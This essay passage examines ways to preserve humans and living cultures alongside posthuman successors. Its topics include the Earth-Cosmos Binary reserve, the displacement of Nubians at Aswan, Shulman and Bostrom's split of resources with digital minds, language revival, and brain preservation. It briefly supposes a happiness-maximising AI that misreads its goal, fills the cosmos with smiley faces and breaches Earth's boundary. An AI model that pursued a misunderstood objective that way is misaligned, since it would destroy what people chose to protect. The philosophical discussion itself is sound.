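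Carlsmith uses the Chinese terms yang and yin, in his own sense, for controlling and letting go. A deep atheist favours yang because letting go requires some trust. Another essay in the series, *On green*, considers the opposite temperament. Its title comes from a colour wheel of personality types, on which green stands for acceptance and harmony with nature. This attitude has something in common with Cohen's idea that people must accept some things as given. Cohen was thinking of what we inherit, but we could take the same attitude towards our successors, leaving some of their features unplanned and being prepared for surprises.

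But complete acceptance would be foolish. A person can object to successors who would kill her without an elaborate theory of value, as Carlsmith says about AI and human extinction. The makers of a new kind of mind also can't avoid influencing it, because leaving its aims to chance is still a decision about them, so they have to ask which influences they can justify.

The most clearly justified limits are on conduct. Predecessors may insist that their successors not kill, enslave or dispossess them, for the same reason that people may insist on this from each other. These limits leave successors a very wide range of aims. It also seems justifiable to give successors knowledge, an ability to weigh evidence, and some sympathy with other beings, because these help them choose, whatever aims they settle on. Sympathy is less neutral than knowledge, but successors without any would be unlikely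 to respect anyone else's freedom.

Fixing successors' final aims is much harder to justify. Habermas's objection to guaranteeing a culture's survival applies equally to guaranteeing the survival of a moral outlook, even if its holders are sure it is right. A civilisation that expects to learn from a long reflection has little reason to assume that its successors could not discover more.

A drawback of leaving aims open is that values may drift over very long periods. Ord notes that the values of a civilisation lasting billions of years might drift so far that something very different would have taken its place. It is unclear whether this would be for better or worse, and one might say that the original civilisation had not survived. A preservationist may find such drift as sad as a sudden replacement. But preventing it for certain would require control over every later generation, which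 would close the future far more than drift would.

One response is to avoid depending on any single set of values. In *A World of Views*, Viktoras Veitas and David Weinbaum imagine a posthuman world of many intelligences, each with its own way of understanding things, that develop by influencing one another and do not have to merge. If one went badly wrong, others could notice and object. A mistaken outlook would also be less likely to determine the whole future, so predecessors would have less reason to try to get every successor's values exactly right.

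Carlsmith explains that deep atheists also distrust competition, because it selects for power rather than goodness. A group that sacrifices something it values to gain an advantage becomes more likely to win, and over time the ruthless groups may crowd out the rest. The initial variety would then give way to a uniformity that probably nobody had chosen.

The objection is a good one against unrestricted competition, but it is weaker against a world in which intelligences follow rules against conquest and share enough power to enforce them. They would not need to agree about much else, and each could keep changing its mind. Predecessors would still have to shape successors enough to give them some reason to follow the rules, and the rules would have to be in force before any one intelligence became strong enough to ignore the others.

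## Can the two sides be given separate places?

Rules against conquest are easier to keep when the parties seldom meet. If two groups want incompatible things, giving each its own planet lets them go on disagreeing about almost everything, which they couldn't do if they shared one. Several writers have therefore proposed settling the dispute between preservation and radical change by giving each side its own territory.

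### The Earth-Cosmos Binary

The most developed proposal is the Earth-Cosmos Binary, Baum and Owe's answer to the Difficult Question of whether humans should give way to something superior. Earth and its surroundings would remain a home for humans and other existing life. Everything else within reach would undergo radical optimisation. The proposal began as a preprint in 2022, and a later version appeared in the journal *Futures* in April 2026 under Baum's name alone. Baum, in *Publications*, a list on his website, describes it as a "rough proposal", and it leaves three variables open:

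- Where the boundary runs. It could lie close to Earth, or it could enclose the solar system or even the whole Milky Way.
- What the optimisers aim at. The standard might be happiness, or a mixture of happiness and other goods. Owe has a candidate of her own, which Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Greening the Universe* summarises as a civilisation that spreads flourishing ecosystems across the cosmos.
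- What happens inside the reserve. Baum and Owe expect life on Earth to carry on much as it does now, perhaps with substantial improvements that stop short of radical ones.

The last variable matters most to the people who would live there. It includes whether they may enhance themselves. Allowing this without limits could end the species, but banning it completely would lead to deaths.

Baum and Owe trace the idea to books of the 1990s. In *Robot* (1998), Hans Moravec suggested letting artificial intelligences and enhanced humans pursue their goals away from Earth, while ordinary humans kept the planet for themselves. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) reverses this: advanced AIs occupy Earth and the inner solar system and push humans outwards. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered turning nearly all of the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce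 as much pleasure as possible, while reserving the Milky Way for humans and other Earth life. Baum and Owe report that he favoured this compromise.

*Sanctuary for Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a different reason for a reserve. It argues that some future without biological humans might be better than one full of them, but that people can hardly consider this fairly while their own survival depends on the answer, which it compares to reasoning with a gun pointed at your head. It recommends promising everyone now alive a permanent refuge, on Earth or in the solar system, before anyone decides what to do with the rest.

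| Proposal | Who keeps a place | Where | What happens elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Ordinary humans | Earth | AIs and enhanced humans pursue their own goals |
| Bostrom | Humans and other Earth life | The Milky Way | Matter becomes hedonium |
| *Sanctuary for Humans* | Everyone now alive | Earth or the solar system | Whatever people choose once they feel safe |
| Baum and Owe | Humans and other Earth life | Earth and a vicinity of any size | Optimisation by a chosen moral standard |

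Promising people a refuge seems likely to reduce the bias that comes from fear, but only if they believe the promise. It would not remove other sources of bias. Someone who is safe may still be attached to human ways of life, though that attachment may be a good reason for their view rather than a distortion. Safety could also make people careless, because a voter whose own planet is secure has less at stake when a committee proposes to fill a distant galaxy with something worthless.

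### Would both sides accept it?

Baum and Owe argue mainly that neither side would give up much. The Sun is one of between 10¹¹ and 10¹² stars in the Milky Way, and the universe has perhaps as many galaxies. Humans have made little use of anything beyond the solar system. Five probes are on their way out, and otherwise people have only observed the light that reaches them. Preservationists would give up the chance to spread, and perhaps some astronomy.

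A committed optimiser can object that if some other arrangement of matter is better than Earth, preserving Earth is still a loss, even if a small one. Baum and Owe grant that the logic is sound and say they cannot definitively reject it. They compare it to the view that people who value rich and complex life should turn a desert into a forest.

A better answer to the optimiser, at least for a very long time, is that converting a dead planet adds more value than converting Earth. Suppose that Earth as it stands is worth 100, an optimised planet of the same size would be worth 200, and a dead planet is worth nothing. Converting Earth gains 100, while converting a dead planet of that size gains 200. Even someone with no bias towards existing things should therefore start with the dead planets and leave Earth until last. The two sides would disagree about Earth only when the dead planets ran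 out, or if Earth's position made it unusually useful at the start.

Baum and Owe also suggest that the Binary might be the best arrangement and not merely a compromise. On Earth, which is full of life, preserving what exists could be worth more than the gain from optimising it, but nearly everywhere else it could be worth less. Cohen's conservatism fits this pattern, because it gives extra weight to valuable things that already exist, and a lifeless rock has little value.

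Some people would object that nobody should remake the cosmos at all. Environmental philosophers such as Holmes Rolston value natural processes even where nothing lives, because those processes created everything there is. Likavčan finds a similar attitude in proposals to protect other worlds, which treat a whole planet or moon as something humans have obligations to. Baum and Owe reply that it is almost unthinkable that turning Earth into another dead planet would be good, so turning dead planets into Earths seems clearly good. Their argument is persuasive for bringing life to dead places, but it gives less support for turning them into hedonium, which nobody has seen and which might have little in common with what makes Earth valuable.

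The compromise can still meet some of these critics' concerns. In one variant, the optimisers leave holes around any planet that has its own inhabitants or some other special value. Baum and Owe call this variant Indigenous Cosmic Cheese, by analogy with Swiss cheese, and present it as a chance to avoid repeating the way settlers treated indigenous peoples on Earth.

Another objection is that the two sides might do better living together. Humans could get help with their problems, and the superior beings might enjoy having humans around as pets or historical specimens. Baum and Owe doubt that Earth would remain much the same under this arrangement, and suggest that beings who liked humans would probably prefer them in something like a wildlife reserve. A stronger reason for mixed living is that the two sides will not start out as separate populations. On the gentle path to enhancement, a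 posthuman may have unenhanced parents living on the same street, and a strict boundary would divide the family.

Another technical worry is that if the universe could contain infinite value, adding or removing a finite amount would not change the total, so the Binary would be no better or worse than rival plans. But this problem affects any theory that adds up value across the cosmos, and it gives no reason to prefer another plan.

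The political argument is that a compromise could prevent a war. Baum and Owe cite Hugo de Garis, who expects humanity to divide deeply over whether to build AI that might replace it, and point out that the world had about 13,400 nuclear weapons in 2020. If developers of advanced technology could all accept the Binary, people who feared replacement would have less reason to fight them.

Giving the two sides separate places helps more with deliberate replacement than with accidents. Baum and Owe discuss an AI that is told to maximise happiness and fills the cosmos with smiley faces. They see an advantage in the Binary because Earth would still have its value, though they concede in a footnote that a failure might also destroy the boundary. The two failures would probably go together, since a machine that misunderstood "happiness" could misunderstand "Earth" too. People who oppose building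 such a machine because they do not trust it would therefore gain little from the boundary.

### Is variety a reason to keep both?

Besides serving as a compromise, a reserve could have value because it makes the cosmos more varied. A separate paper by Baum and Owe on the intrinsic value of diversity covers diversity of every kind, not only the usual social and biological kinds. If variety is good in itself, a cosmos with both humans and posthumans has something that a cosmos with only one of them lacks, even if the posthumans are better in every other way.

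The argument is strongest when the optimisers want only one thing. If they filled 20 billion galaxies with identical hedonium and spared the Milky Way as a reserve, the reserve would contain nearly all the variety in the reachable universe, and one more galaxy of hedonium would add almost nothing new.

The argument from variety is weaker against optimisers who take up Shiller's suggestion of varied artificial creatures, since some of these might closely resemble humans. Designers could not reproduce a people with an unbroken history going back to the first humans, but then the argument rests mostly on the value of that history and little on variety for its own sake.

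Variety is also no reason to keep more humans than would live in Shiller's few small communities. Nor could it justify holding someone in the reserve the way a museum holds on to its only Tintoretto, because no one is obliged to stay human to keep a collection complete.

The same consideration counts against applying a single standard everywhere outside the reserve. Baum and Owe describe "pienaries", in which each moral faction optimises a slice of the cosmos in its own way. This would produce more variety than the plain Binary, and nobody would have to wait for all humans to agree about ethics.

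### How cheap is a reserve?

A reserve would take up a tiny share of what the optimisers could reach. On Ord's figures for reachable galaxies, they would lose one part in 20 billion by sparing the whole Milky Way, about as much as they would lose by starting four months late. The loss from sparing only the solar system would be at least a hundred billion times smaller.

In absolute terms, the loss is enormous. Bostrom's figures for digital minds imply that the energy of one star could support about 10²⁵ lives a century. Someone who thinks that every possible good life counts equally will not be much comforted that this is a tiny fraction of the total, since so many lives would be given up for the sake of a few billion people. A narrower boundary would reduce the loss. If optimisers left Earth its share of sunlight and used the rest, people on Earth would keep their daylight, though their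 night sky would look strange. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so the optimisers would forgo something like 5 × 10¹⁵ lives a century.

Shares can also mislead because economies grow. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose that humanity should use no more than one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials while growth remains exponential. This limit is less restrictive than it sounds, because they estimate that one-eighth of the asteroid belt's iron is more than a million times Earth's known iron ore reserves.

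The one-eighth figure comes from how doubling works. The use of iron since the early Industrial Revolution has grown at about 3.5 per cent a year, which doubles it roughly every 20 years. If a space economy grew at the same rate, it would reach the one-eighth mark after about 400 years. Use would then double to a quarter, then a half, then everything, in only 60 more years. Going further out would add little time. The Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, but it would add only about 60 years. The far larger Oort cloud of comets would add about 80 more after that.

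So the one-eighth rule is a warning threshold, meant to leave enough time to stop. Elvis and Milligan considered setting it earlier, but small errors in the estimated growth rate become large errors over five doublings, and people who warned too soon might lose credibility. They would let the rule lapse if the economy reached a reliable steady state.

The rule also lets people choose which places to spare. Planners could measure planets by surface area and asteroids by mass, and they could offset heavy use of one region with extra restraint in another. Material from Ceres, the largest asteroid, might count double to encourage miners to go elsewhere. Elvis and Milligan admit that such trading invites abuse, as carbon trading did.

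Their arithmetic implies that, under the Earth-Cosmos Binary, a growing civilisation could keep a reserve outside the boundary and run out of resources only slightly sooner. If everything else were in use and demand still doubled every 20 years, breaking into a reserve of one-eighth of all resources would postpone exhaustion by less than four years. This is a good argument for leaving the reserve alone, though it might not convince people who were about to run out.

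However large a reserve preservationists are given, it must eventually have an economy that needs no new materials if it is to last. If the people in it kept expanding at 3.5 per cent a year, they would use up the solar system, comets included, in about 600 years. A hundred billion more solar systems would last them only about another 730 years, even if they could travel between them instantly. In practice, the speed of light would limit their travel and bring shortages much sooner.

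### Preserving each stage in turn

A fixed boundary between the old and the new would become outdated. Optimisers working outwards from the reserve might discover a better standard along the way, and would then face the Difficult Question about what they had already built.

Baum and Owe suggest applying the same solution again. The first optimised region would stay as it was, and the improved method would apply only further out. This gives an Earth-Cosmos Ternary, with three concentric zones. Repeating the step indefinitely gives an "Infinary", a series of rings that each preserve what one generation thought best.

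How much is lost depends on when the better method is discovered. If matter is spread evenly, a sphere with half the radius contains one-eighth of the volume, so a discovery made halfway to the limit leaves seven-eighths of the cosmos for the better method. If the discovery comes nine-tenths of the way out, 73 per cent of the cosmos has already been converted by the old method. Preserving the earlier stage would then mean giving up most of the possible improvement, and the Difficult Question would return on a far larger scale than for Earth. The optimisers would do well to move slowly at first, while they can still easily change their minds.

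The rings might also help to protect Earth. Optimisers who expect better successors have a selfish reason to respect the reserve inside their own ring, since they will soon want the same treatment. But this incentive lasts only while nobody is sure which stage will be the last. If everyone knew, the last stage would have no successors to fear, so the stage before it could not count on its restraint, and so on back to the first.

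### What moved at Aswan, and what did not

These proposals mostly leave existing people where they are and send the change elsewhere. Governments have often moved people to make way for change instead. When Egypt built the High Dam at Aswan in the 1960s, the reservoir flooded Nubia, a stretch of the Nile valley on both sides of the border with Sudan where Nubians had lived for thousands of years.

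In 1960, at the request of both governments, UNESCO launched a campaign to save the region's ancient monuments. New Lines Magazine's *How Egypt’s Aswan Dam Washed Away Nubian Heritage* describes how workers cut up the temples of Ramses II and Nefertari at Abu Simbel and reassembled them above the water. They also moved the temples of Philae, rebuilt the temple of Kalabsha on an island about 30 miles from its original site, and shipped the temple of Dendur to New York, where it stands in the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The campaign, which ended in 1980, helped shape the World Heritage Convention.

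The people had to move too. About 50,000 lived in the Egyptian part of Nubia, according to Peaceful Societies' *Nubians*, and Sudan resettled slightly more, for a total of about 100,000. Egypt moved its Nubians in 1963 and 1964 to new villages near Kom Ombo, north of Aswan. Sudan sent most of its Nubians to Khashm el-Girba, hundreds of miles away on another river, despite demonstrations in Wadi Halfa. Some people refused to leave and lived in shelters made of railway ties.

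Habbob's *Nubian Architectural and Environmental Features before and after Displacement* describes what the Egyptian villagers lost. They had lived in 553 hamlets along the river, mostly among members of their own clan. Their mud-brick houses were built around a courtyard, with a guest room near the entrance. The planners in Cairo offered three standard designs in limestone and concrete and arranged the streets by house size, so each family's new neighbours had the same number of rooms. To save time, they built the new villages close together along a main road instead of near the fields.

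The planners tried to preserve the features of Nubia that showed on a national map, keeping the names of the old villages and their order from north to south. They also wanted every family of a given size to have an equal house. But they dropped the names of the hamlets, which recorded who was related to whom and mattered to residents in their daily lives.

Nubian culture survived the move. Families altered the new houses to suit their customs, and Habbob says they eventually kept much of their heritage. By Patten's test, a culture continues if its members still bring up the next generation. Yet the temples came through the move in better condition than the communities. A temple is mostly an arrangement of stones, which engineers can record and repeat. A hamlet depended on kinship, farming and the river, which nobody could reassemble on a desert site with no roads or water. Even the temples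 lost their original setting. Photographs taken before the flood show Kalabsha's temple close to the village houses.

Enough money and care might have prevented some of this. A posthuman civilisation could perhaps move a whole valley, including its river, and keep every hamlet together. But it would still need to know which relationships held the place together. In Nubia, the residents knew much more about that than the planners did. Habbob reports that officials consulted local leaders, but that many Nubians felt nobody had really listened.

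### Who has to agree, and can they leave?

In June 1963, the 1,363 families of the village of Tūmās wa 'Afya voted on whether to move to a site near Esna, where they had already paid for farmland, or to one near Kom Ombo with the other Nubians. Those who chose Kom Ombo had to give up their claim to the Esna land and accept whatever site the government assigned. On these terms, 999 families chose Esna and 364 chose Kom Ombo. The government had withheld part of the families' compensation in 1954 as a deposit on the Esna land, but by 1970 it had still not quite finished making that land fit to farm.

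The families chose where to go, and the choice mattered to them, but their votes were not consent to leaving because nobody could vote to stay. The American University in Cairo's *Documenting Nubian Culture and Traditions* lists a study from the period on Kanuba, a Nubian community that, by contrast, had voluntarily resettled near Kom Ombo in 1933. Even there, an earlier dam was raising the water, so "voluntarily" may have meant moving before the flood came.

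A choice between a reserve and a transformed world is genuine only if people could live tolerably in either. This condition can fail even if nobody is forced to leave the reserve. If most of a region's young people leave to become posthuman, its schools and hospitals may close, and the rest will eventually have to follow them. Old Nubia had already lost a large share of its men to work in the cities. A society that promises people they may stay human therefore has to keep supporting human places after they can no longer support themselves financially.

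Someone born in the reserve never agreed to live there, and Baum and Owe's version bars Earth life from expanding beyond it. Each generation would therefore need honest information about what lies outside and some way to go there. But if everything outside is hedonium, a person would have nowhere to go. A right of exit would require room for ordinary individuals in at least part of the cosmos outside the reserve, so the optimisers could not decide alone how to use the rest of the cosmos.

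The right to return is just as important, and easy to promise. Egypt's 2014 constitution required the state to bring Nubians back to their home regions within ten years. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a committee set up to carry this out counted as Nubian everyone displaced by the dams since 1902 and their descendants. But a presidential decree in the same year turned 16 border villages into military territory, New Lines Magazine reports, which blocked their return. In a posthuman transition, return might also mean undoing an enhancement. If the enhancement is irreversible, a humans-only reserve would permanently exile anyone who left to try it.

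Dividing the cosmos raises the question of whose agreement is needed. Baum and Owe note that a division would affect everything on Earth and in the accessible universe for ages to come, and that most of those affected could not take part in the decision. Some do not exist yet, and the decision would determine what kinds of beings come to exist. Representatives could speak for those who cannot take part, but that would fall far short of consent.

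Requiring everyone's permission would bring back the problem of too many vetoes. People who would lose their homes or be unable to go on living as they do have the strongest claim. A woman in Lisbon is entitled to refuse to be moved out of the city. Her dislike of what somebody builds in another galaxy counts for much less, but she has some claim to a say in who gets that galaxy, since nobody owned it before.

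This suggests that people who want a change should normally be the ones to move, since otherwise people who don't want it would lose what they have for a benefit they did not ask for. The Binary roughly follows this rule, while *Accelerando* and the High Dam break it. But some people will want to be posthuman and stay in Lisbon, where their friends are. Expelling them for the sake of preservation would be much like the displacement at Aswan, so a defensible reserve would need towns or districts where enhanced and unenhanced people could live together.

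### Who would guard the boundary?

Likavčan observes that supporters of wilderness in space cite the Antarctic Treaty and the US Wilderness Act to show that such protection is feasible. Neither is a close precedent for a human reserve. Antarctica had no native population, and the Wilderness Act defines a wilderness as a place where "man himself is a visitor who does not remain". Elvis and Milligan specify that their own idea of wilderness does not mean land cleared of its indigenous people.

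The advice to act early does carry over. Elvis and Milligan argue that limits are easier to agree on before anyone has an interest in breaking them. Their survey of the solar system would also have to begin early, since visiting each of the nearly 200 round worlds once would take about 130 years at the present rate of launches.

A boundary between the two sides might be hard to maintain. To keep microbes out, one proposal for parks on Mars would have visitors sterilise the outside of their suits and vehicles, stay on fixed routes and leave nothing behind. A human culture is more exposed, because a visitor could change it just by talking, and the residents might want to listen. Total isolation would protect their way of life by keeping them ignorant of the alternatives, but their decision to stay would then be worth very little.

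In most scenarios the optimisers would be far stronger than the people in the reserve, so the boundary would last only as long as the optimisers chose to respect it. Outsiders could also reasonably want inspections, since humans left to themselves might build a rival superintelligence or a weapon that could cross the boundary. A reserve might therefore be less independent than it sounds, because its residents would depend on a guardian they could not remove. The Nubians' experience with the constitution shows that a written right may give little protection when the other side also controls the army.

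### Dividing the resources

Territory is one way to divide the future. Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider dividing resources instead in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They expect that some digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", which turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can. A utilitarian would then seem to owe them everything. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

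- Humans get all the resources.
- Super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, the last option, the split, is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. From an ordinary human point of view, they think it may be more than 90 per cent as good as the first, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. So both sides should be willing to give up some chance of winning outright for a better chance of the split.

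The appeal of the split depends on when it takes effect. A 0.01 per cent share would match everything humans have now only once the economy had grown to 10,000 times its present size. At 3.5 per cent annual growth, that would take more than 260 years, and until then people would be poorer than they are today. Shulman and Bostrom have much faster growth in mind, but humans would still be wise to ask for a guaranteed minimum first and a percentage afterwards.

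A fixed share for each group also avoids a problem with treating individuals equally. If everyone, human or digital, receives the same basic income and digital minds can copy themselves quickly, the payments soon fall below what a human needs to survive. Giving resources to whoever benefits most would be no better for humans, since the money that keeps a person alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. If each individual had one vote, digital minds would also win every election and could then rewrite the property laws.

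The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticises the paper for conflating two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. Each might gain more from a given resource than a human would, or there might be a great many of them. The distinction matters because limits on copying would address the problem of numbers, but not the problem of a single mind that could make better use of a galaxy than all of humanity could.

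Such limits look discriminatory, and Shulman and Bostrom take the comparison with racial supremacy seriously. They test them by asking whether humans would accept the same rules for themselves. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely restrict reproduction, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share one vote with their copies. Societies can apply such rules to digital minds without treating them as inferior.

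Dividing resources among individuals who can do as they like with their share raises another difficulty. A reader of *Sanctuary for Humans* points out that if 95 per cent of people strongly want something not to exist, such as the torture of copies of a controversial politician, the 0.1 per cent who want it can still make it happen in their own part of the universe. The same goes for factions in a pienary. Separate places can settle disputes about taste and ideals, but the victims of cruelty are not better off because it happens far away, so some law would have to apply everywhere.

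Humans would still need a way to keep even 0.01 per cent once they were a tiny and rather slow minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and will design their successors to want the same. They compare this protection to the support societies already give elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

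The digital minds would agree to live separately, but only because someone had designed them to agree. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge this problem, noting that most people would be uneasy about engineering children to respect their elders. They reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and that a mild preference for leaving humans alone need not conflict with its others.

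This is convincing for a preference against robbing or killing people, which predecessors may fairly insist on anyway, but less so for a permanent wish to support a particular share of wealth. Minds that could never question the 0.01 per cent would be no freer than the villagers of Tūmās wa 'Afya, whose ballot left out the option many of them would have wanted. If those minds could question it, humans would have to keep giving them reasons to agree.

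## Can stored data stand in for people and living cultures?

A reserve needs land, money and a guardian who keeps its word for as long as humans last. Information is much easier to look after. A civilisation could record its languages, rituals and libraries, preserve the brains of people who die, and then let the originals end, hoping that somebody could bring them back later. How much this kind of data preservation keeps depends on the original:

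| Original | Information | Living practice | Relationships | Chance of revival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person, as a preserved brain | Perhaps most of her memories, if they lie in the brain's structure | None, since the brain is inert | Broken off, and her friends may be dead when she returns | Unknown, and the result may be a copy |
| A language | Words, grammar and recorded speech, but little that nobody thought to record | Ends with the last speaker | Speakers lose each other, though descendants may still feel the language is theirs | Fair, if the records are good and descendants want it |
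| A ritual | Words, music and movements | Ends when nobody performs it | The line of teachers and pupils ends | Anyone can copy the movements, but perhaps nobody has the authority or belief to perform the rite |
| A document | Nearly all of the text | Reading can resume at any time | Some, such as the names of past owners | High, while people can read the format and the language |

Documents lose the least when stored as data, because a poem is the same poem in any accurate copy. But even a document can contain more than its text. In the thirteenth century somebody scraped the ink off an old manuscript of Archimedes and wrote prayers over it. Nearly eight centuries later, researchers used X-rays and special lighting to read the older text, which included a work that survives nowhere else. If someone had copied out the prayers and thrown the book away, that work would be gone. An original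 may hold things that the copyist didn't notice and that only later instruments can find.

Stored data is a poor substitute for a living ritual. Since the seventh century, with some long gaps, carpenters at the Ise shrine in Japan have put up a new building about every twenty years and taken down the old one. Very little of the timber is old, but each generation of carpenters has learned from the one before. A laser scan of the shrine could record every joint exactly, but it wouldn't train new carpenters.

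### Writing down a language

Linguists who document an endangered language record people telling stories, joking and arguing, and then transcribe and translate the recordings with the speakers' help. They use this material to write a grammar and a dictionary. Nikolaus Himmelmann argued in 1998 that the recordings matter most, because a broad record of how people really talk can answer questions that the linguist writing the grammar never thought to ask.

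Little time remains to make these records. *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham et al., 2022) covers 6,511 languages and estimates that, without intervention, the rate of loss could triple within 40 years, with at least one language disappearing every month. By the end of the century, about 1,500 languages could have no speakers.

Some members of the communities concerned doubt that recordings are the right response. Bernard Perley, an anthropologist who belongs to the Maliseet people of eastern Canada, calls much of this work "zombie linguistics". He objects that experts speak of recordings as if they kept a language alive, when nobody can have a conversation with a recording. He would put more effort into getting people to use the language with each other.

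The two aims need not conflict, as the Wampanoag of south-eastern Massachusetts have shown. Their language, Wôpanâak, went without fluent speakers for well over a century, but it had an unusually large written record. The missionary John Eliot and his Native collaborators printed a complete Bible in it in 1663, and Wampanoag people wrote wills, deeds and petitions in it. In 1993, Jessie Little Doe Baird of the Mashpee Wampanoag tribe helped found the Wôpanâak Language Reclamation Project. She later studied linguistics at MIT with Kenneth Hale, and her daughter became the language's first native speaker in generations.

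The documents left much unclear. Their spelling was irregular, so Baird and the linguists inferred the pronunciation by comparing words with those of related Algonquian languages. These comparisons also supplied some missing words, and the new speakers made up others for things that nobody in colonial Massachusetts owned.

Revived Wôpanâak must differ from the old language. Its pronunciation is partly a reconstruction, and the sources contain a lot of scripture and property law but presumably much less of the language people used to tease their children. The adults who learned it grew up speaking English, and Ghil'ad Zuckermann, a linguist who has studied the revival of Hebrew, argues that revivers always carry over something from their mother tongues. An ancestor who heard Wôpanâak today would probably notice a foreign accent and some odd phrasing.

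The revival was not a failure, since every language changes in three centuries, but it is a poor precedent for replacing a culture with data. For most of the time the documents sat in archives, nobody learned to speak the language from them. The language came back because the Wampanoag were still there, with families who wanted it and children to teach. By Patten's test, their culture had never ended. If no Wampanoag people had survived, posthumans could have become fluent in Wôpanâak from the same Bible and wills, but they would have had no particular reason to, and it is hard to see whose language it would have been.

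### Preserving a brain

A person has no community of descendants who can learn to be her, so a record of her would have to contain her memories and character. Letters and videos hold only a little of either. Brain preservation tries to keep the physical structure that stores them. The best-tested method is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which McIntyre and Fahy published in the journal *Cryobiology* in 2015. Combined with uploading, it would work as follows:

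1. A team pumps glutaraldehyde, a chemical fixative, through the blood vessels. It links the brain's proteins together and locks everything in place.
2. They add antifreeze. As *Structural brain preservation* explains, they have to raise the concentration gradually to limit osmotic damage, which happens when water leaves the cells too quickly.
3. They cool the brain to about −135 °C, at which it becomes a glassy solid without ice crystals.
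4. Somebody stores it, perhaps for centuries.
5. Somebody scans it finely enough to trace its connections and to measure whatever else memory depends on.
6. A computer runs the resulting upload, also called a whole brain emulation, in a robotic or virtual body.

The last two steps are essential, because fixation rules out any biological recovery. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* says the procedure leaves "a very, very dead brain". The main alternative uses antifreeze and cold without a fixative. According to *Biostasis*, a roadmap for research in the field, this alters the brain's molecules less, but it is difficult to get enough antifreeze everywhere without poisoning the tissue or letting ice form. As *honey i shrunk the brain* points out, the human evidence for one recent version comes from a single 73-year-old man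 whose brain had been short of oxygen for two days before he died.

In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit that promotes research on preserving brains, awarded a prize of $80,000 for preserving a whole pig brain by the aldehyde method. Its president, Kenneth Hayworth, watched the brain being rewarmed and took samples to examine. The Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* reports that synapses were well preserved in every region tested and that the connections appear traceable, so a researcher could follow each one back to its neurons. The eight sets of images it released cover less than 0.0001 cubic millimetres in total, or roughly a billionth of a pig's brain. Because Hayworth chose the main locations more or less at random, the rest of the brain probably looks similar. But the result only concerns the brain's structure, and nobody has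 read a memory from the preserved tissue.

The pig also had an advantage that no human patient can legally have, since the pumping began while it was unconscious but still alive. Aurelia Song, the lead author of the 2015 paper and a founder of the preservation company Nectome, describes the consequences in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*. For humans, the work can begin only after a doctor has declared death, and her experiments on rats suggested that it has to start within about twelve minutes. The results get much worse as the delay gets longer:

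| Brain | Delay after death | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pig that won the prize | None | Connections appear traceable |
| Rat, in a Nectome demonstration | 5 minutes | Traceable, even after a night at 60 °C |
| Pig, in Nectome's 2026 study | Under 12 minutes | Connections appear traceable |
| Man of 46 who donated his body | About 90 minutes | Not traceable, and the chemicals never reached some regions |
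| Woman who died by assisted suicide | About 20 hours | Synapses visible, but extensive damage |

The last case comes from *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, a case report in which pathologists removed the brain at an autopsy and soaked it in fixative. Pumping usually works better than soaking, but *Mechanical perfusion in brain banking* (2025), which draws on 77 human donors, notes that several earlier studies also found worse results after longer delays. Soaking is also slow. In *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026) found that antifreeze took about nine months to spread through a fixed human brain. Ice damaged the white matter in samples from one dog when they allowed too little time, but a slower procedure prevented this in samples from a second dog. Their method should be useful to brain banks, but it cannot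 repair decay that occurred before fixation.

So at present, good preservation is plausible mainly for people who choose an assisted death with a team waiting in the next room. Song's launch post for the company's service, *Less Dead*, goes much further, claiming that the procedure keeps enough detail that, according to current neuroscience, long-term memories survive. But Future Timeline (2026) observes that Nectome's pig study recovered no memory, consciousness or brain activity, and that neuroscientists are far from agreed about what such recovery would take.

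*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), a survey of 312 neuroscientists, is the best evidence of their views. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. They gave a median probability of 41 per cent that a brain preserved by the aldehyde method would hold enough information to decode at least some memories, but answers clustered around 75 per cent and around 10 per cent. The median probability for a full emulation that reproduced the original's memories was 40 per cent, rising to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded the electrical activity of that brain's cells during life.

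These figures assume perfect preservation, which the damaged human brains did not have. Fewer than one in eight invitees replied, and two of the three authors work for organisations with an interest in preserving brains. Still, the invitation did not mention preservation, so it probably did not especially attract enthusiasts.

The median respondent expected the first human emulation around 2125. Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* reports that researchers published a complete map of a fly's brain in 2024, with more than 50 million synapses, and a map of a small piece of mouse brain in 2025, with about 500 million. The Foundation puts the human total at 150 trillion, 300,000 times the number in the mouse sample. A map is also only a first step towards emulation. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that a model based on the fly's wiring partly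 reproduced its feeding behaviour, but that behaviour is instinctive and reveals little about what a particular fly had learned.

### Would the upload be the same person?

Even if all six steps work and a computer becomes conscious, remembering a dead woman's childhood, whether she has survived depends on what a person is.

Most advocates of brain preservation hold a pattern view. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* says that a self is a very complex pattern of information, and that it makes no difference what material carries the pattern. Its main argument is that bodies replace about 98 per cent of their atoms every few years, and nobody thinks this kills anyone. It adds that artificial cochleas already do the work of a small part of some people's nervous systems. If the pattern is what survives these changes, it could also survive a move to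 a computer.

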